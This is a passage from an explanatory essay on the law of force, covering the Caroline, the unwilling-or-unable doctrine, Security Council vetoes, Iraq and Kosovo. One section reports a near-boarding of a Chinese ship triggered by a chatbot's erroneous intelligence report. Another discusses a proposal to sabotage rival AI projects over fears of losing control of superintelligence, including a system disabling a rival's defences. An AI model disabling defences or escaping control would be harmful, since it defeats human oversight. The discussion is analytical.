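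A chain of two predictions is even less certain. Suppose that, after an alarm, there is a 27% chance that one state will attack another and, if it does, an 80% chance that the victim will retaliate against a third country. The chance of both is 0.27 × 0.80, or about 22%. If each prediction were 80% likely, the chance of both would be only 64%. Lieblich makes this point about Rubio's argument, although the first prediction was unusually safe in that case because the United States was helping to plan the attack.

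Requiring imminence also seems useful given these numbers. A state that waits for signs such as fuelled missiles or troops at the border uses its warning system only in situations where attacks are far more common. If half of those situations led to an attack, the system would be right about 95% of the time without any improvement to the system itself.

A second source can help if its errors are independent of the first's. In the original example, a second alarm from an equally accurate system raises the chance of an attack from 27% to about 87%. If both systems rely on the same intercepted message, the second alarm may add nothing.

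These figures are illustrative, since nobody has reliable rates for wars between particular states. A government might decide that a 27% risk of nuclear attack is too high to accept, but it would then have to defend starting a war that, by its own estimate, was probably unnecessary.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

An incident during the war with Iran shows how a mistaken warning can gain authority. An intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, and they date the intelligence report to the spring. The US military prepared to intercept the ship, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which notes that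 CNN relied on four anonymous sources.

Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* (2026), citing CNN's account, reports that an analyst at a special operations command in Hawaii asked a chatbot to examine information about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public material with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Two sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board and that aircraft were already in the air. Officials discovered the error shortly before the operation, when they looked more closely at the report.

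The second use of AI made the report look like ordinary intelligence but did not check the facts, so the military had no more evidence than before. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", but this was that person's judgement, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. CNN could not determine what the cargo was or which chatbot the analyst had used.

Boarding the ship might not have required a claim of self-defence, because the law of naval warfare gives navies some power to stop neutral ships they reasonably suspect of helping an enemy. But a forcible boarding based on a false report could still have led China to respond, and the same mistake about a factory could have led to an attack on another state's territory.

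### Sabotaging a rival's AI project

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which applies the logic of preventive action to AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect states to fear a rival close to building superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks), because the rival might use it to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it.

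They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. If one state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals respond with "preventive sabotage". They might start by spying on the project and covertly disrupting its training, then move to open cyberattacks on power supplies and finally to missile strikes on data centres. The expectation of sabotage is supposed to deter each state from trying. The three argue that the leading AI powers are already in this position, so part of their claim is about strategy rather than law.

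Which legal rules apply depends on the method. Spying on a project or covertly corrupting its training may break the rules on sovereignty or intervention, but it isn't force unless its effects are comparable to those of armed force. A missile strike on a data centre would be force and almost certainly an armed attack, and a cyberattack that wrecked a power station could be both. A state that carried out either would need to show that it acted in self-defence or obtain the Security Council's authorisation.

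A state would find it difficult to justify a strike on an AI project as self-defence, because training a model is not an armed attack. As with the reactor at Osirak, the danger lies in what a government might do once the project is finished. A rival could plausibly argue that it would soon be too late to act, since a superintelligent system might disable its defences before it could respond. But it would still lack evidence that anyone had decided to attack. If it thought the project had a 50% chance of success, and that an attack would follow success 20% of the time, the overall chance of an attack would be 10%.

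If a government intercepted an order to use a nearly finished AI system against its nuclear forces, and no other means could stop the attack in time, a strike on the system's data centre might qualify as anticipatory self-defence. The strike would still have to be proportionate, which could be difficult if the data centre also served hospitals or a payment network.

The fear that a rival will lose control of its AI fits Article 51 even less well, because a government that builds a dangerous system carelessly has not decided to attack anyone. The risk of an accident is closer to the emergencies that the plea of necessity covers.

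Missile strikes are also hard to use lawfully as a deterrent, because deterrence works only if the rival knows about the threat, and threatening force is unlawful when using it would be. A public promise to bomb any data centre that trained a sufficiently powerful model would therefore probably breach Article 2(4) before anyone fired a missile. States could avoid this by agreeing on limits and inspections in advance. If a treaty allowed inspectors to stop a training run that exceeded the limit, they would be acting with the host state's consent, and no state would have to claim self-defence.

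## May a state use force against an armed group inside another country?

In 1837, a British force fighting Canadian rebels burned the *Caroline* in the United States, which had not attacked Britain. The same problem arises whenever an armed group shelters in one country and attacks another. Article 2(4) protects the host state from force, but the victim may be unable to stop the attacks without entering the host's territory. If the host consents, its territorial rights are not in dispute. The question is harder when the host refuses or the victim never asks for consent.

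### The "unwilling or unable" doctrine

Under the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, a state that has suffered an armed attack by a group may use force against that group in the host state's territory, without the host's consent, if the host will not or cannot suppress the threat. In *Unwilling or Unable*, Deeks (2012) treats this test as part of the requirement that self-defence be necessary. Force by the attacked state is unnecessary if the host is willing and able to deal with the group.

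Ashley Deeks, an American international lawyer, traces the idea to the law of neutrality. A neutral country must not let either side in a war use its territory as a base. The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel wrote in 1758 that if a neutral let a beaten army recover on its soil and prepare a new attack, the other side could pursue that army there. Later writers and military manuals applied this reasoning to neutrals too weak to keep an army out, and governments extended it to rebels and terrorists. Deeks lists 39 cases over nearly two centuries in which a state used force on another state's territory without its consent because of attacks that came mainly from a third party.

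She found that governments often cited the test but hardly ever explained it, so she proposed six factors for the victim state to consider:

- **Consent.** It should first seek the host's consent or cooperation.
- **The threat.** It should consider how large and sophisticated the group is and how soon another attack is likely.
- **A request.** It should ask the host to act and allow a reasonable time for a response.
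- **Control and capacity.** It should assess whether the host controls the area and has adequate troops or police.
- **The host's plan.** It should judge whether the measures the host proposes would work.
- **Past dealings.** It should consider how the host responded to earlier requests.

Deeks would excuse a state from making a request if the state had very strong reasons to think the host would warn the group. The United States gave this kind of reason for not telling Pakistan before US forces killed Osama bin Laden there in 2011. Pakistan objected to the raid as "unauthorized unilateral action".

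The factors do not settle every case. Deeks herself asks what should happen if the host state can arrest 75% of the fighters but sees no legal basis for using force against the rest. A victim state that expects another attack might conclude that the host is unable to stop the group, while the host might say it is upholding the rule of law.

### Must the host be at fault?

Some lawyers and governments hold that Article 51 allows force on the host's territory only if the group's attack is attributable to the host. A middle position, which Deeks discusses and rejects, would allow it if the host had failed to exercise due diligence. The "unwilling or unable" doctrine does not require the host to be at fault. Assuming a serious enough attack and a real need for force, the three positions give these results:

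| What the host does | Attack must be attributable to host | Host must lack due diligence | Unwilling or unable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the group to attack | Force allowed | Force allowed | Force allowed |
| Knowingly tolerates the group | Usually not allowed | Force allowed | Force allowed |
| Does its best but is too weak | Not allowed | Not allowed | Force allowed |
| Suppresses the group effectively | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |

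Supporters of a wider right of self-defence often cite the Security Council's response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Resolution 1368, adopted the next day, recognised the right of self-defence although the attackers belonged to al-Qaeda, a private group. Resolution 1373 reaffirmed the right on 28 September and required all states to deny terrorists safe haven. Neither resolution authorised force or specified where a victim state could use it. The Taliban government had sheltered al-Qaeda for years and refused to hand over its leaders, so the case is more relevant to a host state that is unwilling to stop an armed group than to one that tries and fails.

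The ICJ read self-defence more narrowly in its 2004 advisory opinion on the wall Israel was building in occupied Palestinian territory. It described self-defence as a response to an attack "by one State against another State" and noted that Israel did not attribute the attacks it faced to a foreign state. It added that the threat came from territory Israel controlled, which distinguished the case from the 2001 resolutions. Judge Rosalyn Higgins objected that Article 51 doesn't say an armed attack must come from a state.

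A year later, in the Congo's case against Uganda, the court rejected Uganda's claim that it was defending itself against rebels based in eastern Congo. It found no satisfactory proof that the Congolese government was involved in the rebels' attacks. It also said that seizing airports and towns hundreds of kilometres from the border hardly seemed proportionate. But it expressly declined to decide whether large-scale attacks by irregular forces could ever justify self-defence. Mexico (2025), in a position paper sent to the UN, therefore reads too much into the judgment when it cites it as confirming that a state may not use force against such groups without the host's consent or the Council's authorisation.

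### The letters about Syria

The main modern test came in Syria. In 2014, the Islamic State group (ISIL) seized large parts of Iraq and Syria. Iraq told the Security Council that the group was attacking it from a safe haven in Syria, and asked the United States to lead strikes against the group. The United States began bombing in Syria that September. It told the Council that it was defending Iraq against ISIL, and itself against al-Qaeda members in Syria. It argued that it could act because the Syrian government was unwilling or unable to stop attacks from its territory.

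Canada, Turkey and Australia sent letters in 2015 that used language similar to the American argument. France cited Article 51 without explaining why it could act in Syria without consent. Germany relied more narrowly on the Syrian government's loss of effective control over the land ISIL occupied. The German argument would not allow a strike on a militant living in a capital that the host government controls, but the American one might.

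Syria had said in August 2014 that it would cooperate against terrorism but would treat uncoordinated strikes as aggression. The United States notified Syria's UN ambassador before the bombing but did not ask for permission. Under Deeks's factors, the United States had a strong case that Syria lacked control and capacity, since ISIL was governing Syrian cities. Its case on consent was weaker. It had political reasons not to ask a government it accused of atrocities, but Deeks excuses a state from asking only when the request would be futile or dangerous.

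After ISIL killed 130 people in Paris in November 2015, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2249, which called on states to take "all necessary measures" against ISIL in the territory it held in Syria and Iraq. The Council normally uses that phrase to authorise force, but the resolution required those measures to comply with international law and did not invoke the Council's power to authorise force. Governments that already considered the bombing of ISIL lawful could read the resolution as support, while Russia could vote for it without accepting that view. The resolution therefore did not settle whether the doctrine is law.

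The practice extended beyond ISIL. American letters from 2021 to 2023 reported strikes on Iran-backed militias in Syria. Mexico considers this kind of expansion more worrying than the original campaign.

### How many states accept the doctrine?

Published counts of the states that support the "unwilling or unable" doctrine differ because they use different criteria. Opinio Juris' *The Absence of Practice Supporting the “Unwilling or Unable” Test* (February 2015) objected that an article in the doctrine's favour cited only two states that officially endorsed it, the United States and Britain. It criticised Deeks for adding Jordan, Bahrain, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Iraq merely because they had attacked ISIL in Syria. A government can join a bombing campaign without adopting every legal argument for it. *Who Is on Board with "Unwilling or Unable"?*, a later article by Deeks and a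 co-author, referred to "a growing number" of supporters.

Mexico maintains that only a handful of states accept the doctrine, and cites letters from the United States, Germany, Canada, Australia and Turkey. It lists objections from Syria, Venezuela, Ecuador, Brazil and Russia, as well as its own. It also counts at least 78 invocations of Article 51 since 2021, but that figure isn't limited to this doctrine.

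Russia has both used and opposed the doctrine that a state may attack an armed group in another country if that country will not or cannot stop the group. In 2002 Russia used this argument to justify attacks on Chechen fighters in Georgia. The United States criticised the bombing, although it used the same test elsewhere. By 2014 Russia was objecting to American action in Syria. Governments seem to accept the doctrine more readily for their own operations than for those of others.

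In February 2021 Mexico held an informal meeting of Security Council members, open to all UN states, to discuss the question. According to the chair's summary (Mexico, 2021), 33 other states spoke. Some invoked the doctrine, while others rejected it, citing non-intervention and insisting on the host's consent or the Council's authorisation. Some also said states were using Article 51 as an excuse to invade. Mexico opposes the doctrine, but it concluded in its summary only that there was no common view.

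Mexico has its own reasons to worry, since Donald Trump once wrote that Mexican soldiers "were unable, or unwilling" to stop a caravan of migrants, according to Just Security's *An Insider’s View of the Life Cycle of Self-Defense Reports*.

The "unwilling or unable" doctrine does not yet appear to be customary law. In 2012, even Deeks found no case in which a state clearly said it followed the test out of legal obligation, although she found none rejecting it either. But this doesn't prove that a state may defend itself only against attacks attributable to the host state. According to Deeks, Jutta Brunnée and Stephen Toope concluded in 2010 that practice had come to allow self-defence against non-state groups and had loosened the required link to a state. Yet in *Self-Defence Against Non-State Actors* (2018), they found that the doctrine lacked consistent and widespread support. A state might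 therefore have a right to defend itself against a group without having a right to enter every country where the group is present.

### Qatar and South Asia

On 9 September 2025, Israel bombed a building in Doha, the capital of Qatar, to try to kill leaders of Hamas, the Palestinian group that attacked Israel in October 2023. The strike killed five people linked to Hamas and a Qatari security officer, but the senior leaders survived. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, compared the strike to the bin Laden raid and said that states must expel terrorists or bring them to justice, "because if you don't, we will".

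Qatar was openly hosting the Hamas leaders and mediating between them and Israel, with American support. It controlled its capital, so Israel could argue only that it was unwilling to act against them, not unable. Two days after the strike, all 15 members of the Security Council, including the United States, agreed a statement that condemned it and supported Qatar's sovereignty but did not name Israel. At the end of the month, according to the White House, Netanyahu expressed regret for violating that sovereignty and promised not to repeat the attack. The reaction shows how little support the "unwilling or unable" doctrine has when the host is a functioning state with powerful allies. It shows less clearly what governments think the law is, because many also wanted to protect the negotiations.

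Pakistan has been on both sides of the argument. In May 2025 India bombed sites in Pakistan after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India said that Pakistan had taken no demonstrable step against terrorists on its territory in the two weeks since the killings. Pakistan denied involvement, called the strikes an act of war and claimed a right to respond in self-defence. The two nuclear powers then fought for four days. Israel supported India's right to defend itself and Turkey condemned the strikes, but most governments urged restraint without judging whether the strikes were legal.

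Pakistan has accused Afghanistan's Taliban government of sheltering militants who attack Pakistan. In March 2026, during a war between the two countries, the Taliban government accused Pakistan of killing more than 400 people in an airstrike on a drug rehabilitation centre in Kabul. Even if a host state shelters militants, that would not make a strike on civilians lawful.

The doctrine also depends on what counts as an armed attack. Mexico argues that the term "non-state actor" is so broad that a government could apply it to almost any group. In June 2026 the US military killed the leader of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan criminal gang, inside Venezuela. Bridgeman, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Key Questions on U.S. Killing Tren de Aragua Leader Inside Venezuela*, ask whether this was murder or an extrajudicial killing. A state claiming self-defence against a gang must show that the gang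 carried out an armed attack, and drug trafficking alone is not one. If the host state consented, the operation would not violate its territorial integrity, but the killing could still be unlawful.

### The victim state as judge

In an emergency, the state that wants to use force also decides whether the host state is unwilling or unable to stop the armed group. Deeks acknowledges that this claim is "easy to make, relatively hard to disprove", and that a state can use it to hide other motives. When Russia said that Georgia could not control the Pankisi Gorge, Georgia replied that it had given Russia detailed information about its police and military plans. No independent body had to settle the disagreement before Russia used force.

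Review afterwards is also weak. According to Mexico, the Security Council left ten reports of self-defence undiscussed in 2020, seven in 2021, one in 2022 and four in 2023. Deeks hopes that clearer factors would help outsiders judge such claims. But she drew most of the factors from victim states' justifications for their own actions, and she accepts that this biases the factors towards states with the power to intervene.

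The "unable" half of the doctrine mainly affects weak countries. Armed Cuban exiles raided Cuba from Florida in the 1960s, but few governments would have accepted a Cuban right to bomb the exiles' bases there. A host that has done its best to stop an armed group may also have committed no wrong. A critique on Just Security argues that supporters haven't explained what happens to such a host's right to be free from force, or to its right of self-defence. If the intervention is lawful, it is hard to see how the host may lawfully shoot down the intervening state's aircraft, but if it may, both sides could be acting lawfully in the same fight.

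Defenders reply that the alternatives leave the victim without a remedy. Deeks argues that a state bound by a rule requiring the host's involvement would have to endure repeated attacks from a country whose government had lost control, and would probably ignore the rule. A due diligence rule would bar any response if the host made a sincere but useless effort. Compensation would come after people had died, and a poor host might be unable to pay it.

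This reply is persuasive in a case like Iraq's in 2014, when ISIL held territory, was still attacking and was plainly beyond Syria's control. But it justifies giving the victim some remedy, not making the victim the only judge. A narrower rule could require a public request to the host, evidence that the host had lost control of the area, and an end to the operation once the host regained it. Such a rule would still have allowed strikes on ISIL's strongholds if someone had first made the request to Syria, but it would not have allowed the strike on Doha.

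## Who can authorise force, and what if the Security Council is blocked?

A government that can't claim self-defence can ask the UN Security Council to authorise force. No other body can give that permission under the Charter, and any of the Council's five permanent members can veto it.

### How the Council votes

Article 24 of the United Nations Charter gives the Security Council primary responsibility for keeping the peace, and under Article 25 all UN members agree to carry out its decisions. Its strongest powers are in Chapter VII. Under Article 39, the Council decides whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Under Article 41, it can then order measures short of force, such as trade sanctions. If it considers that these would be inadequate or have already failed, Article 42 allows military action.

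The UN Charter provides for standing agreements under which countries would make troops available to the Security Council. No country ever signed one, so the Council authorises willing states to use force instead.

China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have permanent seats on the Council. The General Assembly elects the other ten members to two-year terms. Under Article 27, a resolution on anything except procedure needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it. An abstention by a permanent member doesn't count as a veto.

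On 4 June 2025, the Security Council voted on a draft resolution calling for an immediate and permanent ceasefire in Gaza. All ten elected members had sponsored it, according to Global Issues' *US vetoes Security Council resolution demanding permanent ceasefire in Gaza* (2025). With China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom also in favour, it had 14 votes, five more than it needed. It failed because the United States, a permanent member, voted against it. It would have passed if the United States had abstained, or if the only vote against had come from an elected member.

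A draft can also fail without a veto, because any seven members can keep it below nine votes by abstaining. These five votes show the possible results:

| Subject of the vote | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force against Iraq, November 1990 | 12 | 2 (Cuba, Yemen) | 1 (China) | Adopted |
| Gaza ceasefire, June 2025 | 14 | 1 (United States) | 0 | Vetoed |
| Renewal of the UN force in Abyei, between Sudan and South Sudan, November 2025 | 12 | 0 | 3 (China, Pakistan, Russia) | Adopted |
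| Shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, April 2026 | 11 | 2 (China, Russia) | 2 (Colombia, Pakistan) | Vetoed |
| Russian draft on the UN mission in Western Sahara, October 2026 | 3 | 1 (United States) | 11 | Too few votes |

### What Resolution 678 allowed

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. The UN Security Council demanded that Iraq withdraw the same day, in Resolution 660, and imposed sanctions four days later. On 29 November, *Security Council resolution 678* (1990) authorised states cooperating with Kuwait's government to use "all necessary means", the Council's usual wording for authorising force.

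The permission would take effect only if Iraq had not complied by 15 January 1991. The states could act to enforce Resolution 660 and the later resolutions on Iraq, and "to restore international peace and security in the area". The Council also asked them to keep it regularly informed.

But the Council set no end date and did not command the operation, and restoring peace in the area could mean many things. The American-led coalition began bombing on 17 January and had driven Iraq out of Kuwait by the end of February. It stopped without trying to take Baghdad. In April the Council set the terms of a formal ceasefire in Resolution 687, which required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and any nuclear weapons programme.

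### Did the old permission revive in 2003?

Twelve years later, the United States and Britain relied on the same permission to invade Iraq. They argued that the ceasefire had suspended the authority in Resolution 678 without ending it, and that a material breach, meaning a serious enough violation, of the disarmament terms Iraq had accepted as a condition of the ceasefire would revive it. They could cite a precedent from January 1993, when American, British and French aircraft bombed Iraqi missile sites after the Council's president had declared Iraq in material breach. The UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, said that the raid had a mandate under Resolution 678.

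On 8 November 2002, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441. In it, the Council found Iraq in material breach, gave it a final opportunity to comply, and recalled its earlier warnings of "serious consequences". Inspectors were to report any further failure to comply, and the Council would then meet to "consider the situation". The resolution did not contain the phrase "all necessary means". The American and British ambassadors told the Council that the resolution involved no "automaticity", meaning that a new breach would not automatically lead to war. But the American ambassador added that it did not stop any state from enforcing earlier resolutions if the Council failed to act.

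The United States thought that each state could judge for itself whether there had been a breach, while Britain thought that the Council had to decide, and argued that it had already done so in Resolution 1441. Lord Goldsmith, the British attorney general, explained the difference in confidential advice to the prime minister, Tony Blair, on 7 March 2003. He wrote that there was a "reasonable case" for relying on the revived authority, but that the safest legal course was to get another resolution. Ten days later he told parliament, without those reservations, that the authority had revived.

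Supporters of the invasion pointed out that the Council had promised only to "consider" a further breach, not to decide what to do about it. Opponents replied that there was little point in requiring a meeting if states could go to war whatever happened there. They also argued that only the Council could end the ceasefire, because the ceasefire was the Council's own and the Council had reserved any "further steps" to itself in Resolution 687.

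Opponents of the 2003 invasion of Iraq had the better argument. The Security Council had authorised force in 1990 to reverse Iraq's conquest of Kuwait, and overthrowing Iraq's government in 2003 was a different aim. Britain, the United States and Spain had also sought a further resolution, but they withdrew their draft on 17 March, when France was threatening a veto and they had not secured the nine votes needed. The invasion began three days later. Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, called it illegal in 2004. The Council later regulated the occupation and authorised a multinational force in Iraq, but never declared the invasion lawful.

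The missing end date made the dispute possible. To withdraw permission it gave without a time limit, the Council needs a new resolution, which the states using the permission may be able to veto. David Caron, an American international lawyer, called this the "reverse veto" in 1993. An expiry date avoids the problem but gives more power to members that want an operation to stop. *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the mandate of the UN mission in Western Sahara ran out on 31 October, after 35 years, because Russia had vetoed one draft resolution on its future and only three Council members had voted for the other.

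### Haiti, Gaza and the Strait of Hormuz

The Council still authorises force when no permanent member objects strongly enough to veto it. On 30 September 2025 it allowed states to turn a Kenyan-led police mission in Haiti into a larger force to fight armed gangs, for an initial twelve months. The force also had the consent of Haiti's government, which wanted the help.

On 17 November 2025 the Council authorised an international stabilisation force in Gaza. The force may use "all necessary measures" to carry out its mandate, consistent with international law, and its authority expires at the end of 2027 unless the Council acts again. China and Russia abstained in both votes. Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, warns in its *Monthly Forecast January 2026* (2026) of significant challenges in carrying out both resolutions.

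In 2026 Bahrain and other Gulf states sought action to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, which had largely closed to trade during the war with Iran. France, Russia and China opposed approving force, according to The Journal's *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution*. The sponsors removed all references to offensive action, and the final draft encouraged states to coordinate defensive efforts, such as escorting merchant ships. Russia and China still vetoed it on 7 April.

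Xinhua's *UN Security Council fails to adopt draft resolution on Strait of Hormuz* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, describes objections to the draft. Russia's ambassador said it blamed Iran alone and did not mention the American and Israeli attacks. Iran's ambassador called it "political and legal cover" for further unlawful acts. A text about defensive escorts would have been weak cover for a bombing campaign. But after Iraq, and after NATO's disputed use of the 2011 Libya authorisation, governments have good reason to worry about how others will later interpret a resolution.

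### What others can do after a veto

The General Assembly gave itself a larger role in November 1950, during the Korean War. The Council had been able to recommend help for South Korea that June only because the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings. Once the Soviet delegate returned, the Council could take no further action. In the Uniting for Peace resolution, the Assembly decided that if a veto stopped the Council from doing its job, the Assembly would take up the matter and could recommend collective measures, including armed force in response to a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.

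Nine members of the Council can refer a crisis to the General Assembly, and no permanent member can veto the referral because the vote is procedural. A majority of the Assembly can also call an emergency session itself. The Council has made eight referrals and the Assembly has used the procedure five times on its own initiative, according to Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026). In 1956 Britain and France vetoed resolutions on the Suez crisis while preparing to attack Egypt. The Assembly then called for a ceasefire and set up a peacekeeping force, which entered Egypt with the Egyptian government's consent. American financial pressure on Britain was also a major reason the invasion ended.

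The Assembly has recommended force through this procedure only once, in February 1951, when it asked states to assist the UN operation in Korea. Security Council Report notes that lawyers disagree about whether this added anything to the Council's earlier decisions. The Assembly can recommend that states help a country under attack, which they may already do as collective self-defence. Many lawyers doubt that the Assembly could make lawful a war that would otherwise breach Article 2(4), because it can't give binding orders and the Charter reserves enforcement to the Council.

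The General Assembly's recommendations can still have practical effects. After Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the Assembly condemned the invasion. Later that year it recommended a register of the damage, which the Council of Europe, a regional human rights organisation, set up in 2023.

Since April 2022, the Assembly has also had to debate every veto within ten working days, unless it is already holding an emergency session on the subject. Liechtenstein led the campaign for this rule, which had produced 13 debates by the end of 2025. On 10 November 2026, the Assembly discussed Russia's Western Sahara veto. In *ONU*, Le360, a Moroccan outlet hostile to Russia's position, quotes Russia's deputy ambassador defending the veto as a mechanism of "deterrence and correction". The Rio Times' *Russia Faces UN Assembly Over Sahara Veto* explains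 that the Assembly cannot overturn the veto.

Regional organisations can mediate disputes, but Article 53 of the UN Charter forbids them to take enforcement action without the Council's authorisation. The United States tested this rule during the 1962 missile crisis, when its navy relied on a recommendation from the Organization of American States to stop ships carrying weapons to Cuba. American lawyers argued that a recommendation was not enforcement action because it bound nobody, and that the Council could tacitly authorise a regional operation by not condemning it. But the United States could veto any condemnation, so the second argument would have let it authorise its own operation.

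### For and against the veto

The great powers would not have joined the United Nations without a veto. Any member of the governing council could block action in the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, which the United States never joined. At San Francisco in 1945, the four sponsoring governments said in a joint statement that they could not be expected to accept a duty to act on "a decision in which they had not concurred". The American senator Tom Connally told critics that defeating the veto would mean tearing up the Charter, and then tore up his copy of the draft.

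The veto also keeps the Council from ordering a war against a nuclear power. In February 2022, 11 members voted to deplore Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Without a veto, nine votes would have been enough to authorise an attack on Russia. Those governments might not have voted for an attack, and great powers can still fight on their own account, but the veto stops a majority from turning such a war into a UN operation.

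Any permanent member can veto a resolution, so a state that wants the Council to authorise force must persuade its rivals among them not to block it. This makes authorisation hard to get without a good case. Early in 2003 the United States presented intelligence on Iraq's supposed weapons to the Council, and most members remained unconvinced that war was justified. The intelligence was wrong, and a council of US allies might have approved the invasion based on it. But rivals can also block a good proposal for selfish reasons, so a refusal is much weaker evidence about a proposal's merits than an approval.

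The main objection is that the veto lets five states block enforcement against themselves. Russia can veto enforcement against its invasion of Ukraine, and in February 2025 it also blocked an amendment that would have reaffirmed Ukraine's territorial integrity. The United States has used most of its vetoes since 1970 to protect Israel. Britain and France last used their vetoes in December 1989, when they joined the United States in blocking a resolution that condemned the American invasion of Panama.

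The *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) gives these totals at 7 April 2026, leaving out two vetoes cast in private meetings:

| Permanent member | Vetoes | Since 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, later Russia | 156 | 42 |
| United States | 94 | 27 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 |
| China | 22 | 19 |
| France | 18 | 0 |

Russia and China have since vetoed an American draft to extend the monitoring of sanctions on Iran (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*), and Russia cast another veto over Western Sahara. The totals also understate the veto's influence, because governments often withdraw or weaken a draft when they expect a veto.

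As a partial remedy, Article 27(3) of the Charter requires a member that is party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully. Members often obeyed this rule until 1951, but have rarely done so since 1960. Even if they all obeyed it, a permanent member could still veto sanctions or force against itself, because the rule doesn't apply to votes on those measures under Chapter VII.

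Abolishing the veto would require every permanent member to ratify an amendment to the Charter. France and Mexico have instead proposed that permanent members voluntarily give up the veto in cases of mass atrocity. According to Security Council Report, 107 states support the proposal, but France is the only permanent member among them.

### Does a blocked Council leave states free to act?

Some lawyers, including the American scholar Michael Reisman, have argued that states gave up the right to use force in exchange for collective protection, and should recover some of that right if the Council fails to protect them. Supporters can also point out that Article 24 gives the Council "primary", not sole, responsibility.

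The Charter's drafters knew that vetoes would sometimes stop the Security Council from acting. They kept the right of self-defence for a state under armed attack, but gave states no general permission to use force in other cases. In the Corfu Channel case, the ICJ rejected Britain's claimed right of intervention "whatever be the present defects in international organization". The Charter gives the Council "primary" responsibility for peace and security, which leaves room for the General Assembly to make recommendations, but that is different from allowing each state to act alone.

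A state acting alone would also have to decide whether the Council was failing or had simply said no. Before the invasion of Iraq, Blair suggested that Britain might go ahead despite an "unreasonable" veto. Goldsmith advised him that the Charter contained no such exception. He added that a French veto would be hard to call unreasonable if most world opinion opposed the war. If states could act whether the Council approved or refused, they would gain only political support by asking, and the Council would no longer restrain them.

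A state under attack can still defend itself when a veto blocks the Security Council. Ukraine has not needed the Council's permission to defend itself since 2022, and other governments have lawfully armed it. Respecting a veto is much worse for people whose own government is killing them, because there is usually no attack on another state to justify self-defence. NATO faced this problem in Kosovo in 1999, when it bombed Yugoslavia without the Council's authorisation.

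## May outsiders use force to stop mass atrocities?

Humanitarian intervention is the use of force by states in another country, without its government's consent, to stop mass killing there. The best-known case is NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. The legal dispute is about interventions that the Security Council has not authorised, which would need a new exception to the ban on force. People often confuse these with the responsibility to protect, a commitment UN members made in 2005. Under it, each state must protect its population from atrocities, and if a state fails to do so, others may act through the Council, using a power the Council already has.

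### Kosovo

Kosovo was a province of Serbia, the larger of Yugoslavia's two remaining republics. Most of its people were ethnic Albanians, and in 1998 Serbian forces responded to an armed uprising by attacking villages. In September the Security Council demanded a ceasefire, by 14 votes to none with China abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Demands All Parties End Hostilities and Maintain a Ceasefire* (1998). It did not authorise force, and NATO never asked it to, because Russia and China would probably have used their vetoes. Yugoslavia's president, Slobodan Milošević, then rejected a peace agreement that the Kosovo Albanians had signed, and NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March 1999.

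The UN Security Council's *3988th Meeting* (1999) records that evening's debate. Russia's ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, spoke first and said that NATO had no legal basis for its action and that the bombing would itself have devastating humanitarian consequences. The American ambassador then said that nearly 250,000 people had fled their homes and that NATO was acting to avert a catastrophe, but he conceded that the rebels' provocations had contributed to the crisis.

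Two days later Russia, Belarus and India proposed that the Council demand an end to the bombing. The proposal lost by 3 votes to 12, and seven of the 12 governments that voted against it were outside NATO. The United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Demand for Cessation of Use of Force* (1999) reports several reasons for voting no. Britain called the bombing "an exceptional measure to prevent an overwhelming humanitarian catastrophe". France and the Netherlands stressed that Yugoslavia had broken agreements the Council had endorsed, while Slovenia argued that the Council's responsibility for peace was primary but not exclusive. The vote showed wide sympathy for NATO's aims, but it didn't authorise the bombing.

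During NATO's 78 days of bombing, Yugoslav forces drove more than 800,000 Kosovo Albanians out of the country and killed thousands. Human Rights Watch estimated that the bombs killed about 500 civilians. Milošević withdrew his forces in June. Most of the refugees returned within weeks, and many Serbs then fled for fear of revenge.

In 2000 an independent commission set up by Sweden and led by the South African judge Richard Goldstone and the Swedish politician Carl Tham called the Kosovo intervention "illegal but legitimate". It was illegal because the UN Security Council had not approved it. The commission considered it legitimate because diplomacy had failed and the bombing freed most of Kosovo's people from oppression. But nobody could have known on 24 March, when the bombing began, that the campaign would succeed, so its success can't show that the decision to start it was right. The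 commission also found that the bombing had created conditions that made the mass expulsions feasible, although it blamed Yugoslav forces for them.

### Why most states refused a general right

In April 2000 the Group of 77, which represented about 130 developing countries, rejected "the so-called 'right' of humanitarian intervention", saying it had no basis in the UN Charter or the general principles of international law. The group also insisted that even humanitarian aid should require the host state's request or approval. At a meeting of the group's ministers, according to Global Policy Forum, one speaker objected to intervention "on the basis of criteria defined by the few". Many of these countries had been colonies of European powers that claimed to be civilising them, and few could expect to intervene themselves.

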